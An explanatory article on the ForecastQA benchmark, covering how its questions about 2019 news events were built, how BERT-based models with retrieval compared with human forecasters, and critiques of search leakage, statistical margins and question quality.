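# ForecastQA: how early language models compared with humans at forecasting news events

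## What ForecastQA asks and how its questions were made

ForecastQA tests whether a language model can forecast news events from articles published beforehand, using 10,392 questions about events of 2019. The best model in the original experiments answered 60.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for people who read the same articles and 79.4% for people who could search the web.

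Woojeong Jin, Xiang Ren and colleagues made the dataset at the University of Southern California's INK Lab and Information Sciences Institute. They first posted the work in May 2020, then presented it as *ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the best model's score as 61.0%, while the abstract on the institute's site gives 60.1%. Both put the gap to human performance at about 19 points, which fits 60.1% but not 61.0%.

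Jin and colleagues objected that earlier automated forecasting relied mostly on structured data. These data were either time series, such as monthly counts of protests, or event-based knowledge graphs, which record news as entries of the form "country A threatened country B on this date". A program can look for regularities in thousands of such entries, but somebody has to choose the categories first. Details that don't fit them are lost, such as the reason a government gave for a threat or a hint that it might back down. Human forecasters mostly work from ordinary prose. Jin and colleagues wanted a test that required models to do the same and was large enough to train them as well as grade them.

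### The task

Each item has a question Q, a set of answer choices C and a date t_Q, the time constraint. There is also a collection of news articles D, each with its own publication date t_d. For a given question, the model may use only the articles in

D_Q = { d in D : t_d < t_Q }

and must return one choice from C. On their project page, Jin and colleagues describe the time constraint as the last date on which the question is still a forecasting question. After that date the answer may be in the newspapers, and finding it becomes a matter of search.

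The date filter separates ForecastQA from standard machine reading tests, where a program has to locate an answer that is somewhere in the text. In ForecastQA, no usable article should contain the answer, so a model has to find articles that bear on the question, work out from them what has been happening, and guess what comes next. Even finding the articles is difficult, because a search program normally looks for a document that answers the question, and here it has to look for one that would have helped someone predict the answer.

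One ForecastQA question is who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019. The answer is South Korea, which announced on 12 August that it would remove Japan from its list of trusted trading partners. Trade between the two countries continued under stricter export rules. The article that Jin and colleagues present with the question dates from January 2019, too early to report the decision.

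That January, Japan and South Korea were quarrelling over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the Second World War. South Korea's supreme court had ruled against one of those companies in October 2018, and in January a lower court approved the seizure of some of its assets. The two countries' militaries were also disputing whether a South Korean warship had locked its targeting radar onto a Japanese patrol plane. None of this was about trade policy. To get from this news to the answer, a forecaster would have to make three reasonable but uncertain guesses: that South Korea was the country whose relations with Japan were getting worse, that the legal and military quarrel might spread to trade, and that it would last until August.

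The question was much easier for anyone with later news. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays, and after that South Korean retaliation in kind was an obvious possibility. The gold article is the later news story from which the question comes. With a gold article from August, the time constraint falls on 1 August, so articles from July are allowed. The difficulty of a ForecastQA question therefore depends a lot on which of the permitted articles a model gets.

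### From news article to question

Organizers of forecasting tournaments write questions in advance and wait for the outcomes. This is the cleanest method, but it is slow. Jin and colleagues instead wrote questions about events that had already happened, phrased them as if they hadn't, and relied on the date filter to hide the outcomes. This immediately gave them thousands of questions with known answers.

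ForecastQA began with 509,776 articles published by 21 news outlets between 2015 and 2019. The 2019 articles supplied the events to ask about. To answer a question, a model may use any article in the collection published before the question's date.

Crowdworkers, people paid by the task over the internet, then received gold articles from 2019 and wrote questions about the events in them. They had to word each question as though the event had not happened yet, which is why the Japan example uses the future tense and includes "in August 2019". The date also sets a time limit, without which "Who will drop Japan as a trading partner?" would have no definite answer.

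Some questions are yes-or-no. The others have four choices: the correct answer and three distractors, which are wrong answers meant to look plausible. The difficulty of any multiple-choice test depends largely on its distractors. If the correct answer is South Korea and the distractors are three countries on good terms with Japan, the question mostly tests whether the model has heard of South Korea's quarrel with Japan. The same question would be harder if the distractors were countries with trade grievances of their own.

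Jin and colleagues then set the time constraint, t_Q, to the first day of the month in which the gold article appeared. If the gold article is from 20 August, every article from 1 August onwards is off limits, including nineteen days of news before the gold article. A cut-off on the eve of publication would have kept more information, but newspapers often report the same event for days, so an earlier story might have given the result away. Because usable articles must be strictly earlier than t_Q, the gold article is never available, even when it appeared on the first of the month. The gap between the cut-off and the gold article is at most thirty days, so most questions are about the near future, however old the most useful article is.

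The rule can still allow questions whose answers were already public. A gold article from 3 August may describe something known in July, and a crowdworker reading the article may not notice. So three people checked each question, judging whether somebody limited to articles from before the time constraint could guess the answer but not know it.

That standard excludes two kinds of question. Asking in which month of 2019 Canada will hold its federal election fails because the law had fixed the date and anyone could look it up. Asking for next week's winning lottery numbers fails because no amount of reading helps. The remaining questions should be ones where evidence changes the odds without settling the answer. Jin and colleagues discarded 31% of the questions. If that share applies to everything the crowdworkers wrote, they wrote roughly 15,000. This high rejection rate suggests that writing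 a real forecasting question after the event is difficult, even with instructions. Critics have since found faults in some of the questions that were kept.

| | Yes-no | Four-choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 5,903 | 4,489 | 10,392 |
| Test set | 584 | 508 | 1,092 |

The other 9,300 questions were for training models and for tuning them before the final test.

Jin and colleagues also labelled 100 questions by the reasoning skills each one needs, often more than one. The Japan example requires some plain language understanding (to "drop" a trading partner is to change its legal status), a grasp of dates, and a view about what a court ruling might lead to. In describing the task, they emphasise causal and temporal relations between events, followed by the forecasting judgement itself. The labels record what they thought a question required, but a model may get the right answer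 in some other way, for instance by picking the country that newspapers mention most often alongside Japan.

### Finding articles and choosing an answer

Half a million articles are far too many to give a model of that period, so a search program has to pick a few. The standard formula for the job is BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query. For a document d and a query with words w, the score is

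score(d) = Σ_w IDF(w) × f(w,d) × (k + 1) / [ f(w,d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ]

Here f(w,d) is the number of times the word appears in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length in the collection. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words, so "Japan" counts for more than "will". The constant k limits the effect of repetition, so a tenth "Japan" adds much less to the score than the second. The constant b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents, which tend to contain more of every word.

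The BM25 formula does not represent meaning. Given the Japan question as a query, it ranks articles higher if they contain "Japan", "trading" and "partner", and many of those will be about Japan's dealings with the United States or the European Union. An article on wartime labour and a court in Seoul could be better evidence, even though it may share only the word "Japan" with the question.

BERT, a language model Google released in October 2018, turns the articles into an answer. It converts each word in a passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. Google trained it on books and English Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having it predict them from the rest. The base version has about 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the large version has about 340 million.

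BERT answers multiple-choice questions by scoring the choices rather than writing an answer. Researchers usually join the question to each choice in turn and run the pair through the model, and a small added layer turns the resulting vector into a score. A standard function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training on questions with known answers adjusts the whole model so that the correct choice tends to get the highest probability. BERT receives only the question and the choices in the closed-book version of the test, while in the retrieval setting it also receives articles from before the time constraint that the search program found.

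BERT's age is an advantage in this test because its training text predates October 2018 and so cannot cover the events of 2019. A model trained on later text might already have learned that South Korea dropped Japan, and filtering the articles by date would not prevent it from using that information.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most probable choice is correct. Random guessing would get half of the yes-no questions and a quarter of the four-choice ones right, for an accuracy of (292 + 127) / 1,092, or 38.4%, on the test set. With 1,092 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, so a difference of a point or so between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

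Accuracy also ignores confidence. A model that gives South Korea 51% and a model that gives it 99% get the same credit, which is a strange way to grade forecasts. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

N is the number of questions, p_ic is the probability that the model gives to choice c of question i, and y_ic is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always puts all the probability on a wrong choice scores 2.

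Suppose a model gives South Korea 0.5 and the three other countries 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. South Korea is correct, so the score for this question is

(0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36

If the correct answer had been the country given 0.3, the same forecast would have scored 0.76, slightly worse than the 0.75 for spreading the probability evenly over all four. An even spread scores 0.5 on a yes-no question and averages about 0.62 across the mix of questions in the test set, so a model with a Brier score above that average would have done better by spreading its probability evenly on every question.

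The squaring rewards honest probabilities. Suppose the evidence makes "yes" 70% likely on a yes-no question. A forecaster who answers 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, which is better than the 0.6 expected for one who rounds up to certainty, even though both are equally accurate.

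## Test scores: BERT models against human readers

### How the models combined ten articles

BERT can process at most 512 word pieces at a time, which is a few hundred words of English and too little for ten news articles. Jin and colleagues therefore had BERT process each article separately and added an aggregator, which combines the results before the model chooses an answer.

BERT processes each answer choice with each article separately, so a four-choice question with ten articles takes forty passes. Each pass produces a vector. In the Japan example, "South Korea" has ten vectors, one per article, and so does each of the other countries. The aggregator reduces each choice's ten vectors to one, which the model uses to score that choice.

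One of the aggregators was max-pooling, which takes the largest value at each position. If x_ij is the j-th number in the vector for article i, the combined vector has

m_j = max(x_1j, x_2j, ..., x_10,j)

The order of the articles does not affect the result. Suppose, to simplify, that one of the numbers is high when an article reports a worsening quarrel between Japan and the country in the answer choice. Max-pooling keeps that high value whether the article dates from January or July, so a quarrel followed by a reconciliation gives the same result as the reverse.

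The other aggregator was a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a small network that goes through the vectors in date order and keeps a running summary h. At article i it drafts a new summary g_i and blends it with the old one:

g_i = tanh(W x_i + U (r_i ⊙ h_{i−1}))

h_i = (1 − z_i) ⊙ h_{i−1} + z_i ⊙ g_i

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and W and U are tables of numbers learned in training. The GRU computes r_i and z_i, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the new article's vector and the old summary. r_i controls how much of the old summary goes into the draft, and z_i controls how much of the draft replaces the old summary. If an entry is 0.8 in the old summary and −0.4 in the draft, and the matching entry of z_i is 0.75, the new entry is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, so the latest article has mostly overridden the old summary. A GRU can therefore learn to give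 more weight to a July reconciliation than to a January quarrel, if the training questions contain enough such cases.

The most accurate model added a closed-book branch, in which BERT processed the question and the choice without any article. The model used this branch's output together with the combined article vector. This makes sense when the search program returns poor articles, because the model can use its background knowledge independently of them.

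### The scores

| Forecaster | Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 37.8% |
| BERT-large, closed-book | Question and choices | 57.6% |
| BERT-large with GRU | Ten retrieved articles | 59.1% |
| Best model | Ten retrieved articles, plus closed-book branch | 60.1% |
| People | The same ten articles | 71.2% |
| People | Google Search, limited by date | 79.4% |

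The random score is slightly below 38.4%, the long-run average for guessing, presumably because it comes from an actual set of random guesses.

The articles improved the models' scores very little. Closed-book BERT-large scored 19.8 points above random guessing, and the best model scored only 2.5 points higher than that, or about 27 more correct answers out of 1,092. Most of the best model's improvement over guessing was therefore possible without any news from 2019. The model had general knowledge from BERT's original training, and the 9,300 ForecastQA questions outside the test set could have taught it what sort of answer tends to be correct.

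Even the lead of 27 correct answers could be luck. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison depends only on those that one got right and the other got wrong. By the usual statistical test, a lead of 27 is distinguishable from chance only if there were fewer than about 190 such questions. The GRU model's 1.5-point lead over the closed-book model is about 16 questions, for which the limit is under 70. Two models with accuracies near 60% could easily differ on more questions than either limit allows.

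Other figures for the best model are in circulation because Jin and colleagues revised the paper several times. The first preprint, from May 2020, gave 61.6% and had no human score. The September 2020 version gave 61.0%, which was 18.4 points below the web-search human score of 79.4%. The final version, which is the one to cite, gives 60.1% and a gap of 19.3 points. The abstract in the conference proceedings combines the September accuracy with the final gap. The changes between versions are no larger than the model's margin of error, so they don't affect any conclusion about how models compare with people.

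### The human test

Jin and colleagues gave 150 of the test questions to seven computer science graduate students and took the majority vote as the human answer.

The human scores of 71.2% and 79.4% come from majority votes by a small group of students, and a majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-no question right, and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right 84% of the time. In one version of the test the students all read the same ten articles, so their mistakes must have been related to some extent, and the real benefit was probably smaller. Still, a typical student working alone probably did worse than the group, and the gap between one student and one model was probably smaller than the published gap.

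The students were also answering questions about the past. The human scores first appeared in September 2020, so the students most likely took the test that year, when the events were at least several months old. Some of them would have remembered that South Korea dropped Japan. Jin and colleagues therefore had students skip any question on which they could not set aside what they knew of the outcome. On average, each student skipped 28.3% of the questions, or about 42 of the 150. If all seven students considered every question, that left about five votes per question.

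Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, objected that a retrospective human baseline is unrealistic. They instead compared models with forecasts that people had made in tournaments before the events took place. They also pointed out a difference relevant to ForecastQA: a researcher can train a model on old news and ask it what came next, but people already know how things turned out.

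Skipping deals with outcomes that a student consciously remembers, but it is less effective against vaguer knowledge. A student who had forgotten the August 2019 announcement might still remember that Japan and South Korea were in a trade dispute that summer. That student could honestly answer the question and would find "South Korea" the obvious choice, even if none of the ten articles mentioned trade. BERT had no equivalent advantage, because its original training text ended in 2018. People also tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened, and this hindsight bias is hard to notice in oneself.

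The skipping rule could also have lowered the human scores. The students who follow East Asian politics are the most likely to remember what South Korea did and skip the question, which leaves the vote to those who know the least about the subject. A real forecasting team would listen to its specialists. The published results don't show whether losing the specialists lowered the human score more than vague memories raised it. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap would vanish.

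### Dividing the gap

The 19.3-point gap compares a model that had ten articles with people who had a search engine. The same-articles human score makes it possible to divide the gap in two:

79.4 − 60.1 = (71.2 − 60.1) + (79.4 − 71.2)

19.3 = 11.1 + 8.2

When people and the model have the same articles, 11.1 points of the gap remain. People gained the other 8.2 points by searching for themselves. Some of that gain may come from skill, since a person who finds nothing useful about trade can try "Japan South Korea dispute" instead. Some may also come from having more sources, because Google covers far more than the 21 news outlets in the ForecastQA collection.

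With only 150 questions in the human test, all of these numbers are rough. The margins of error below are calculations from the sample sizes and do not come from the paper. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives margins of about ±7 points for each human score and ±3 for the model. The margin on the 11.1-point difference is about ±8, so the true difference between people and the model on the same articles could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points. For the full 19.3-point gap, the range is about 12 to 26. People were very probably better than the model in both comparisons, but the division of the gap into 11.1 and 8.2 points is much less certain. If the two human scores came from separate samples, the 8.2-point gain from searching would have a margin of almost ±10, so the true gain could be zero. The margin would be smaller if both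 scores came from the same questions.

With the same articles, people led the model by 4.3 points on yes-no questions and by 16.5 points on four-choice questions. (Weighted by the test set's mix of questions, these leads average about 10 points rather than the overall 11.1, probably because the 150 questions had a somewhat different mix.) If about 80 of the 150 were yes-no questions, the margin of error on the 4.3-point lead is roughly ±10 points, so the lead is too small to show that people were better than the model on those questions. The margin on four-choice questions is about ±12 points, which is smaller than the 16.5-point lead.

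One possible reason for the difference is that knowledge helps more on four-choice questions. Someone who can rule out two of the four countries doubles their chance of guessing correctly, and even an article that never mentions trade may be enough for that. A yes-no question can't be narrowed down this way. It often depends on whether something will happen by a deadline, and even a careful reader may still be unsure after reading the articles.

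### Did the search engine reveal the answers?

People gained 8.2 points from searching, but that figure is reliable only if Google hid everything published after the time constraint, and later research gives good reason to doubt that it did.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date limit on 393 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They set the limit to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that day. At least one page contained major information from after that day for 71% of the questions, and at least one page gave the answer directly for 41%.

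Google tries to date a page by when it was first published, but the contents may be newer. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, the search returned a missile database that first went online in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to a story about a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. A comprehensive timeline can also give away an answer by not listing an event. If it runs to 2025 and lists no war between the United States and Iran, that shows there was no such war by 2024.

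These pages made a large difference to forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-no questions for which the search had revealed the answer and gave them to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only the clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that contained major later information or the answer itself. Their version of the Brier score is half the size of the one in ForecastQA, so the equivalent figures are 0.484 and 0.216.

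The students in the ForecastQA test probably saw less leaked information than the 41% suggests, because they would have opened far fewer than 100 pages per question and were searching fairly soon after the events. Pages are updated over time, so leaks become more common. El Lahib and colleagues found leaked information on about 46% of pages when the date limit was in 2021 or 2022, but on 27% when it was in 2025. The grading was also imperfect. The language model agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and with 100 pages per question, a few mistakes could cause a question to be counted as leaked.

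It would not take many leaks to matter, though. Suppose searching gave people no honest advantage, so that without leaks they would still have scored 71.2%. If the search revealed the answer on a share s of the questions, and people always used it, their score would be

71.2 + s × (100 − 71.2)

This reaches 79.4 when s is about 28%, so leaks on 28% of the questions could account for the whole 8.2 points. Leaks on 10% could account for nearly 3 points.

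Google's ranking of results can help a forecaster even when none of the pages contains later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 outbreak, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. They suspect that Google's present-day ranking system, which it applies to old pages too, favours pages that later events made important. Similarly, a student searching in 2020 for Japan's trading partners might have found South Korea higher in the results than a reader in July 2019 would have.

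Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word-matching methods to avoid the ranking problem, because these contain no knowledge of later events. BM25 is one such method, and it searched a fixed collection of dated articles. The 71.2% that people scored with the BM25 articles is quoted less often than the 79.4%, but it is a better basis for comparison because Google could not have affected it. The students' own memories could still have affected the score.

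### Brier scores

The models look worse on the Brier score than they do on accuracy.

The table compares the most accurate model with a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every answer the same probability. That forecaster's scores follow from the formula and are not results from the paper.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Yes-no | Four-choice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.616 |
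| Most accurate model | 0.537 | 0.650 | 0.589 |

On yes-no questions, the most accurate model did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50/50. It did better on four-choice questions, which brought its overall score slightly below 0.616.

Overconfidence is the likely cause. Take a forecaster who is right on a share a of yes-no questions and always gives the chosen answer a probability of p. The expected Brier score is

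2 × [a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p²] = 2 × [(p − a)² + a(1 − a)]

The term (p − a)² is the penalty for claiming more or less confidence than the record justifies. Setting the whole expression equal to 0.5 shows that once p exceeds 2a − 0.5, the forecaster does worse than by always answering 50/50. For someone who is right 65% of the time, that limit is 80% confidence. At 85% they score 0.535, close to the model's 0.537, whereas claiming 65% would have given them a better score of 0.455.

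Closed-book BERT-large, which was given no news articles, had the best overall Brier score of all the models, 0.543. Adding the articles and the extra components raised accuracy by 2.5 points but made the probabilities worse. The most accurate model is the better choice for someone who only needs a single best guess, if its small lead is real, but the closed-book model would have been more useful for decisions that depend on the probabilities, such as how much to bet or how many supplies to stockpile.

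Overconfidence of this kind is often easy to reduce. One standard method divides a model's scores for the choices by a constant greater than one before converting them to probabilities. This pulls the probabilities closer together without changing the top choice, so accuracy stays the same. The constant can be fitted on questions set aside for tuning. The poor Brier score therefore reflects how the model expressed its confidence more than its ability to pick the right answer.

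Jin and colleagues reported no human Brier scores, so it is unknown how far ahead people were by this measure. A majority vote gives an answer but no probability. Treating every vote as 100% certain would give people a score of 2 × (1 − 0.712) = 0.576 with the same articles, which is worse than closed-book BERT-large, and 0.412 with web search. That would be unfair to the students, who were surely unsure of many answers and would have scored better by giving lower probabilities for them. People picked the right answer more often in ForecastQA, but the test did not measure how well they judged their own certainty.

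## Why the models fell short: controlled experiments and error analysis

A wrong answer in ForecastQA can come from the search program, the aggregator or BERT itself. Jin and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time and by reading 50 of the best model's mistakes. They ran several of the experiments on BERT-base, which takes less compute to train than BERT-large but is somewhat less accurate (55.4% versus 59.1% with ten articles and the GRU aggregator).

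### Better articles

Retrieved articles raised the accuracy of BERT-large by only 1.5 points when the GRU combined them. The simplest explanation would be poor articles, so Jin and colleagues compared BM25 with two other search methods.

TF-IDF is an older method related to BM25. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of times a word appears by the word's rarity, so an article that mentions Japan ten times scores ten times as high for that word as an article that mentions it once. With a typical setting of k = 1.2 and articles of average length, the BM25 score would be only about twice as high.

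DPR, or dense passage retrieval, which Facebook researchers released in 2020, compares vectors instead of words. One BERT model turns the question into a vector q, another turns each passage into a vector p, and the score is

q · p = Σ_j q_j p_j

DPR can give a high score to a passage that shares no words with the question, so in principle it could connect "trading partner" with an article about export controls. But its developers trained it on questions paired with Wikipedia passages that contained the answers, and ForecastQA's date filter is meant to remove such passages.

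Jin and colleagues used BM25 to retrieve articles for their main results, and neither of the other two retrieval methods raised a BERT model's accuracy above 60.1%. This doesn't show whether good articles would improve accuracy, since all three methods might miss them.

In an experiment in the first preprint, adding articles chosen by people raised accuracy from 64.4% to 65.0%. That gain would be about seven questions on the full test set. It suggests that bad search results were not the main obstacle, because articles chosen by people should then have helped far more. Both figures are above the 61.6% reported for the preprint's best model, so the experiment presumably used a different set of questions.

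People reached 71.2% with the same articles, which also suggests that the search program, BM25, wasn't the main problem. This evidence is limited because Jin and colleagues gave no score for people who had read no articles, so we can't tell how much of the 71.2% came from the articles and how much from what the students already knew. If the students would have scored 68% from the questions alone, the articles helped them almost as little as they helped BERT.

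### The order of events

With BERT-base, the GRU, which processes the articles in date order, scored 55.4%, compared with 54.2% for max-pooling, which ignores order. Jin and colleagues inferred that the order of events helps with forecasting.

The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Jin and colleagues published no significance tests, and a lead of 1.2 points is about 13 questions out of 1,092. By the same test as for the main scores, that lead is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 45 questions were answered correctly by exactly one of the two models. Since each model was wrong almost half the time, there could easily have been more such questions than that.

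The two aggregators also differ in more than their use of order, because the GRU has parameters to train and max-pooling has none. The GRU has about 3.5 million parameters if its summary is as long as BERT-base's 768-entry vectors. It might have done better because it learned which articles to ignore, whatever their dates. A cleaner test would keep the GRU and shuffle the articles, and a drop in accuracy would show that order mattered.

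Jin and colleagues also tried giving the models the publication dates directly, for example by writing the date before the article's text or attaching a numerical code for the date to the article's vector. This could help even a GRU, because reading a January article before a July article gives it their order but not the six-month gap between them.

The dates made the GRU worse but improved max-pooling by up to 1.4 points, which would bring it to about 55.6%, level with the GRU. Perhaps max-pooling benefited because it had no other information about time, while the GRU already had the order and the dates only added clutter. But noise could produce the same mixed pattern. Max-pooling had clearly beaten the GRU in the first preprint, and because the ranking reversed between versions of the paper, a lead of 13 questions is weak evidence.

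Dates may still matter to a forecaster. The ForecastQA collection goes back to 2015, and BM25 ranks articles without regard to their age, so old news could easily have displaced recent news among the ten articles.

### Reading an article that contains the answer

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues removed the need to forecast by giving BERT-base the gold article, which reports the event in question. In a second version, they gave it only the evidence sentence, which contains the answer.

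| What BERT-base received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten retrieved articles, max-pooling | 54.2% |
| Ten retrieved articles, GRU | 55.4% |
| Gold article | 76.9% |
| Evidence sentence | 84.4% |

Jin and colleagues concluded from these scores that the questions are answerable. A model would still struggle with a badly garbled question, or one whose marked answer was wrong, even when given the right sentence, so at 84.4% there can't be very many of those. The scores don't show whether anyone could have forecast the answers from earlier news. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which presents a later benchmark built from daily news, repeats the gold-article test on newer models and likewise treats it as reading comprehension, not forecasting.

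The same scores also show a weakness in BERT-base's reading. Even with the gold article, it got 23.1% of the questions wrong, or about 252. Its score of 76.9% was slightly below the 79.4% scored by people who could search the web but were supposed to answer without seeing the outcome. The 2.5-point difference is too small to mean much by itself, because the human score has a margin of error of more than six points, and the model's gold-article score was 81.2% on the questions set aside for tuning. But the model should have scored much higher than the people, since it had a report of the event and they had to predict it.

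BERT-base got 44.6% of questions wrong with the retrieved articles and the GRU. With the gold article, which states the answer, it got 23.1% wrong, so slightly less than half of the errors were removed. A model that so often misses a stated answer will probably also miss many of the fainter clues in older articles. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore be due to weaker reading rather than weaker forecasting.

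Some of the shortfall came from BERT's input limit of 512 word pieces. The average gold article has 720. If the question and an answer choice use about 30, only around two thirds of an average article fits. Newspapers usually put the main facts first, which reduces the effect of the cutoff, but a crowdworker could have based a question on a detail near the end.

The evidence sentence solves this problem and also removes the need to find the relevant sentence among dozens of others. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points, or about 82 questions. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from restoring missing text and how much from removing distracting text. A test that shortened every gold article to 512 word pieces but kept the evidence sentence could separate the two effects.

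The 15.6% of questions that BERT-base missed even with the evidence sentence are harder to explain. Some of the sentences may be unclear without the one before them, such as those that begin with "He" or "The company". Others may require some arithmetic or inference, and some questions are probably faulty. BERT-large, the most accurate model, is better at reading comprehension than BERT-base and would presumably have missed fewer, so these numbers overstate its reading problem by an unknown amount.

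### More training and a newer model

The models might also have improved with more training data. Jin and colleagues trained a model on increasing numbers of questions, plotted its accuracy, and extended the curve to project 70% accuracy with 100,000 training examples.

A set of 100,000 questions would be nearly eleven times the 9,300 outside the test set. At the original project's 31% rejection rate, crowdworkers would have to write about 145,000 questions to get that many good ones. The projection also assumes that the learning curve keeps its shape well beyond the data, but learning curves often flatten. Starting from the best model's 60.1%, accuracy would have to rise by almost three points with every doubling of the training set.

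Even if the projection is right, it doesn't show what the model would learn from more training questions. Closed-book BERT-large scored 57.6% without reading any news articles, so a model can get many questions right without them. Extra questions could teach it how crowdworkers write distractors, or how often the answer to a "Will..." question is no. A learning curve for the closed-book model would help test this. If both curves rose together, the extra questions would be improving the model's guesses rather than its use of the articles.

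The other obvious remedy is a better language model. Jin and colleagues tried two successors to BERT from 2019. Google's ALBERT saves memory by reusing the same parameters in every layer. Facebook trained RoBERTa for longer than BERT and on about ten times as much text. RoBERTa-large reached 61.3%. The researchers put these results in an appendix rather than the main table because the newer models' training text might have revealed the outcomes of some questions.

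The precaution was sensible because RoBERTa's training text included 63 million news articles collected between September 2016 and February 2019, a period that overlapped with the first two months of the events in ForecastQA. Those articles could have covered an event in January, though not South Korea dropping Japan in August.

RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much general text as BERT, including a great deal of recent journalism and possibly some of the answers. Its 1.2-point lead over the best BERT model amounts to about 13 questions, which is well within the margin of error. More general text therefore did not fix whatever limited BERT, and this conclusion hardly depends on whether the leak was real.

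### Fifty wrong answers

Jin and colleagues then took 50 questions that the best model had answered wrongly and judged what went wrong in each. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points accuracy would rise if every error of that kind in the whole test set were corrected, calculated from the best model's error rate of 39.9%.

| Cause of the error | Share of the 50 | Largest possible gain |
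|---|---|---|
| Missing common sense | 32% | 12.8 points |
| Irrelevant articles | 28% | 11.2 points |
| Misused evidence | 24% | 9.6 points |
| Numbers | 8% | 3.2 points |

A few invented questions show how such errors can arise.

Suppose a question asks who will win when the New York Giants play the Washington Redskins in September 2019. BM25 retrieves articles containing "Giants" and "Redskins", such as reports of earlier games. The teams had each won one of their two games in 2018, so those reports don't favor either team. With a time constraint of 1 September, the newest articles could cover the Giants' four preseason wins in August but not their regular season, which began on 8 September. The Giants lost their first two games that season, replaced quarterback Eli Manning with the rookie Daniel Jones, and then lost their star running back to an injury a week before they played the Redskins.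 The Giants won that game 24–3. A question about the margin of victory would also have been numerical, and even an expert could only have guessed at 21 points.

Relevant evidence can also mislead a model. Suppose a question asks whether Angela Merkel will step down as German chancellor in June 2019. In October 2018 she had announced that she would give up her party's leadership but remain chancellor until her term ended in 2021. A search would probably find that news, and a careful reader would answer "no". A model that has learned to connect similar phrases may answer "yes" because "Merkel" and "step down" appear in both the question and the article. The prompt can also affect how well newer models use the same evidence. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested several models on questions from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament and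 found that their forecasts were less accurate when the prompt presented the task as fiction, even though the news articles were the same.

Common sense includes facts that newspapers leave out because readers already know them. In October 2019 the International Olympic Committee announced that it would move the marathon at the Tokyo Olympics to Sapporo, much further north. Suppose a question asks beforehand what will cause the move, and the choices are heat, earthquakes, a strike and a lack of hotels. Anyone who knows that Tokyo is very hot in August, and that running a marathon in such heat is dangerous, can pick the answer without an article that states it.

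The percentages are much less reliable than the categories. With only 50 errors, each of the three large shares has a margin of error of about ±12 or 13 points, which is too wide to establish which cause was most common. The four shares add up to 92%, which leaves four of the 50 errors without a category.

The first preprint reported the same 28%, 24% and 32% for a different best model. Its fourth category was "ambiguous questions", at 12%. A new sample of 50 errors would match all three counts only about once in 300 tries, even if the true shares had not changed. The most likely explanation is that the old figures stayed in the paper when the model changed. If so, they describe an earlier model's errors, and the last column of the table is only a rough guide to the final model's.

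Another problem is that Jin and colleagues sorted only wrong answers. If BM25 also returned irrelevant articles for 28% of the questions that the model got right, then irrelevant articles would not explain the errors. The experiment with articles chosen by people is better evidence because it changed the articles and measured the effect. The gain was 0.6 points, a small fraction of the 11.2 in the table, probably because a model with better articles can still misread them or lack the common sense to use them.

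### Reasoning over dated evidence

Jin and colleagues concluded that their models were poor at reasoning over articles from different dates. Their measurements support part of this conclusion, since the models gained very little from the retrieved articles and did not consistently improve when given the publication dates.

ForecastQA offers two hypotheses to explain these results. The first is that the ways it represented dates may have been too weak to help. The second is that BERT fails to encode the relations between events that are useful for forecasting, such as the one between a court ruling against a foreign company and later retaliation by that company's government. BERT learned by filling in missing words, which may teach it that "court" and "ruling" often appear together without teaching it what rulings tend to lead to.

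None of the experiments tested that idea separately from the weaker reading seen in the gold-article scores. An experiment could do this by adding a plain statement of the missing relation to the retrieved articles, such as that countries in a legal dispute sometimes restrict trade with each other. A large gain in accuracy would suggest that BERT could read the evidence but lacked the relation. If accuracy barely changed, weak reading would be the more likely problem.

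## Objections to the questions, and later comparisons of models with people

ForecastQA measures forecasting only if its questions were clear and still unresolved when the permitted articles appeared. Zou and colleagues called the questions "often nonsensical or ambiguous". They blamed the use of crowdworkers with no forecasting experience and the absence of the background notes and definitions that come with tournament questions. One of their examples, "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?", doesn't specify the article or what the volunteers were for. They wrote that a high percentage of the questions had such faults, but gave no count, and they were presenting a rival dataset.

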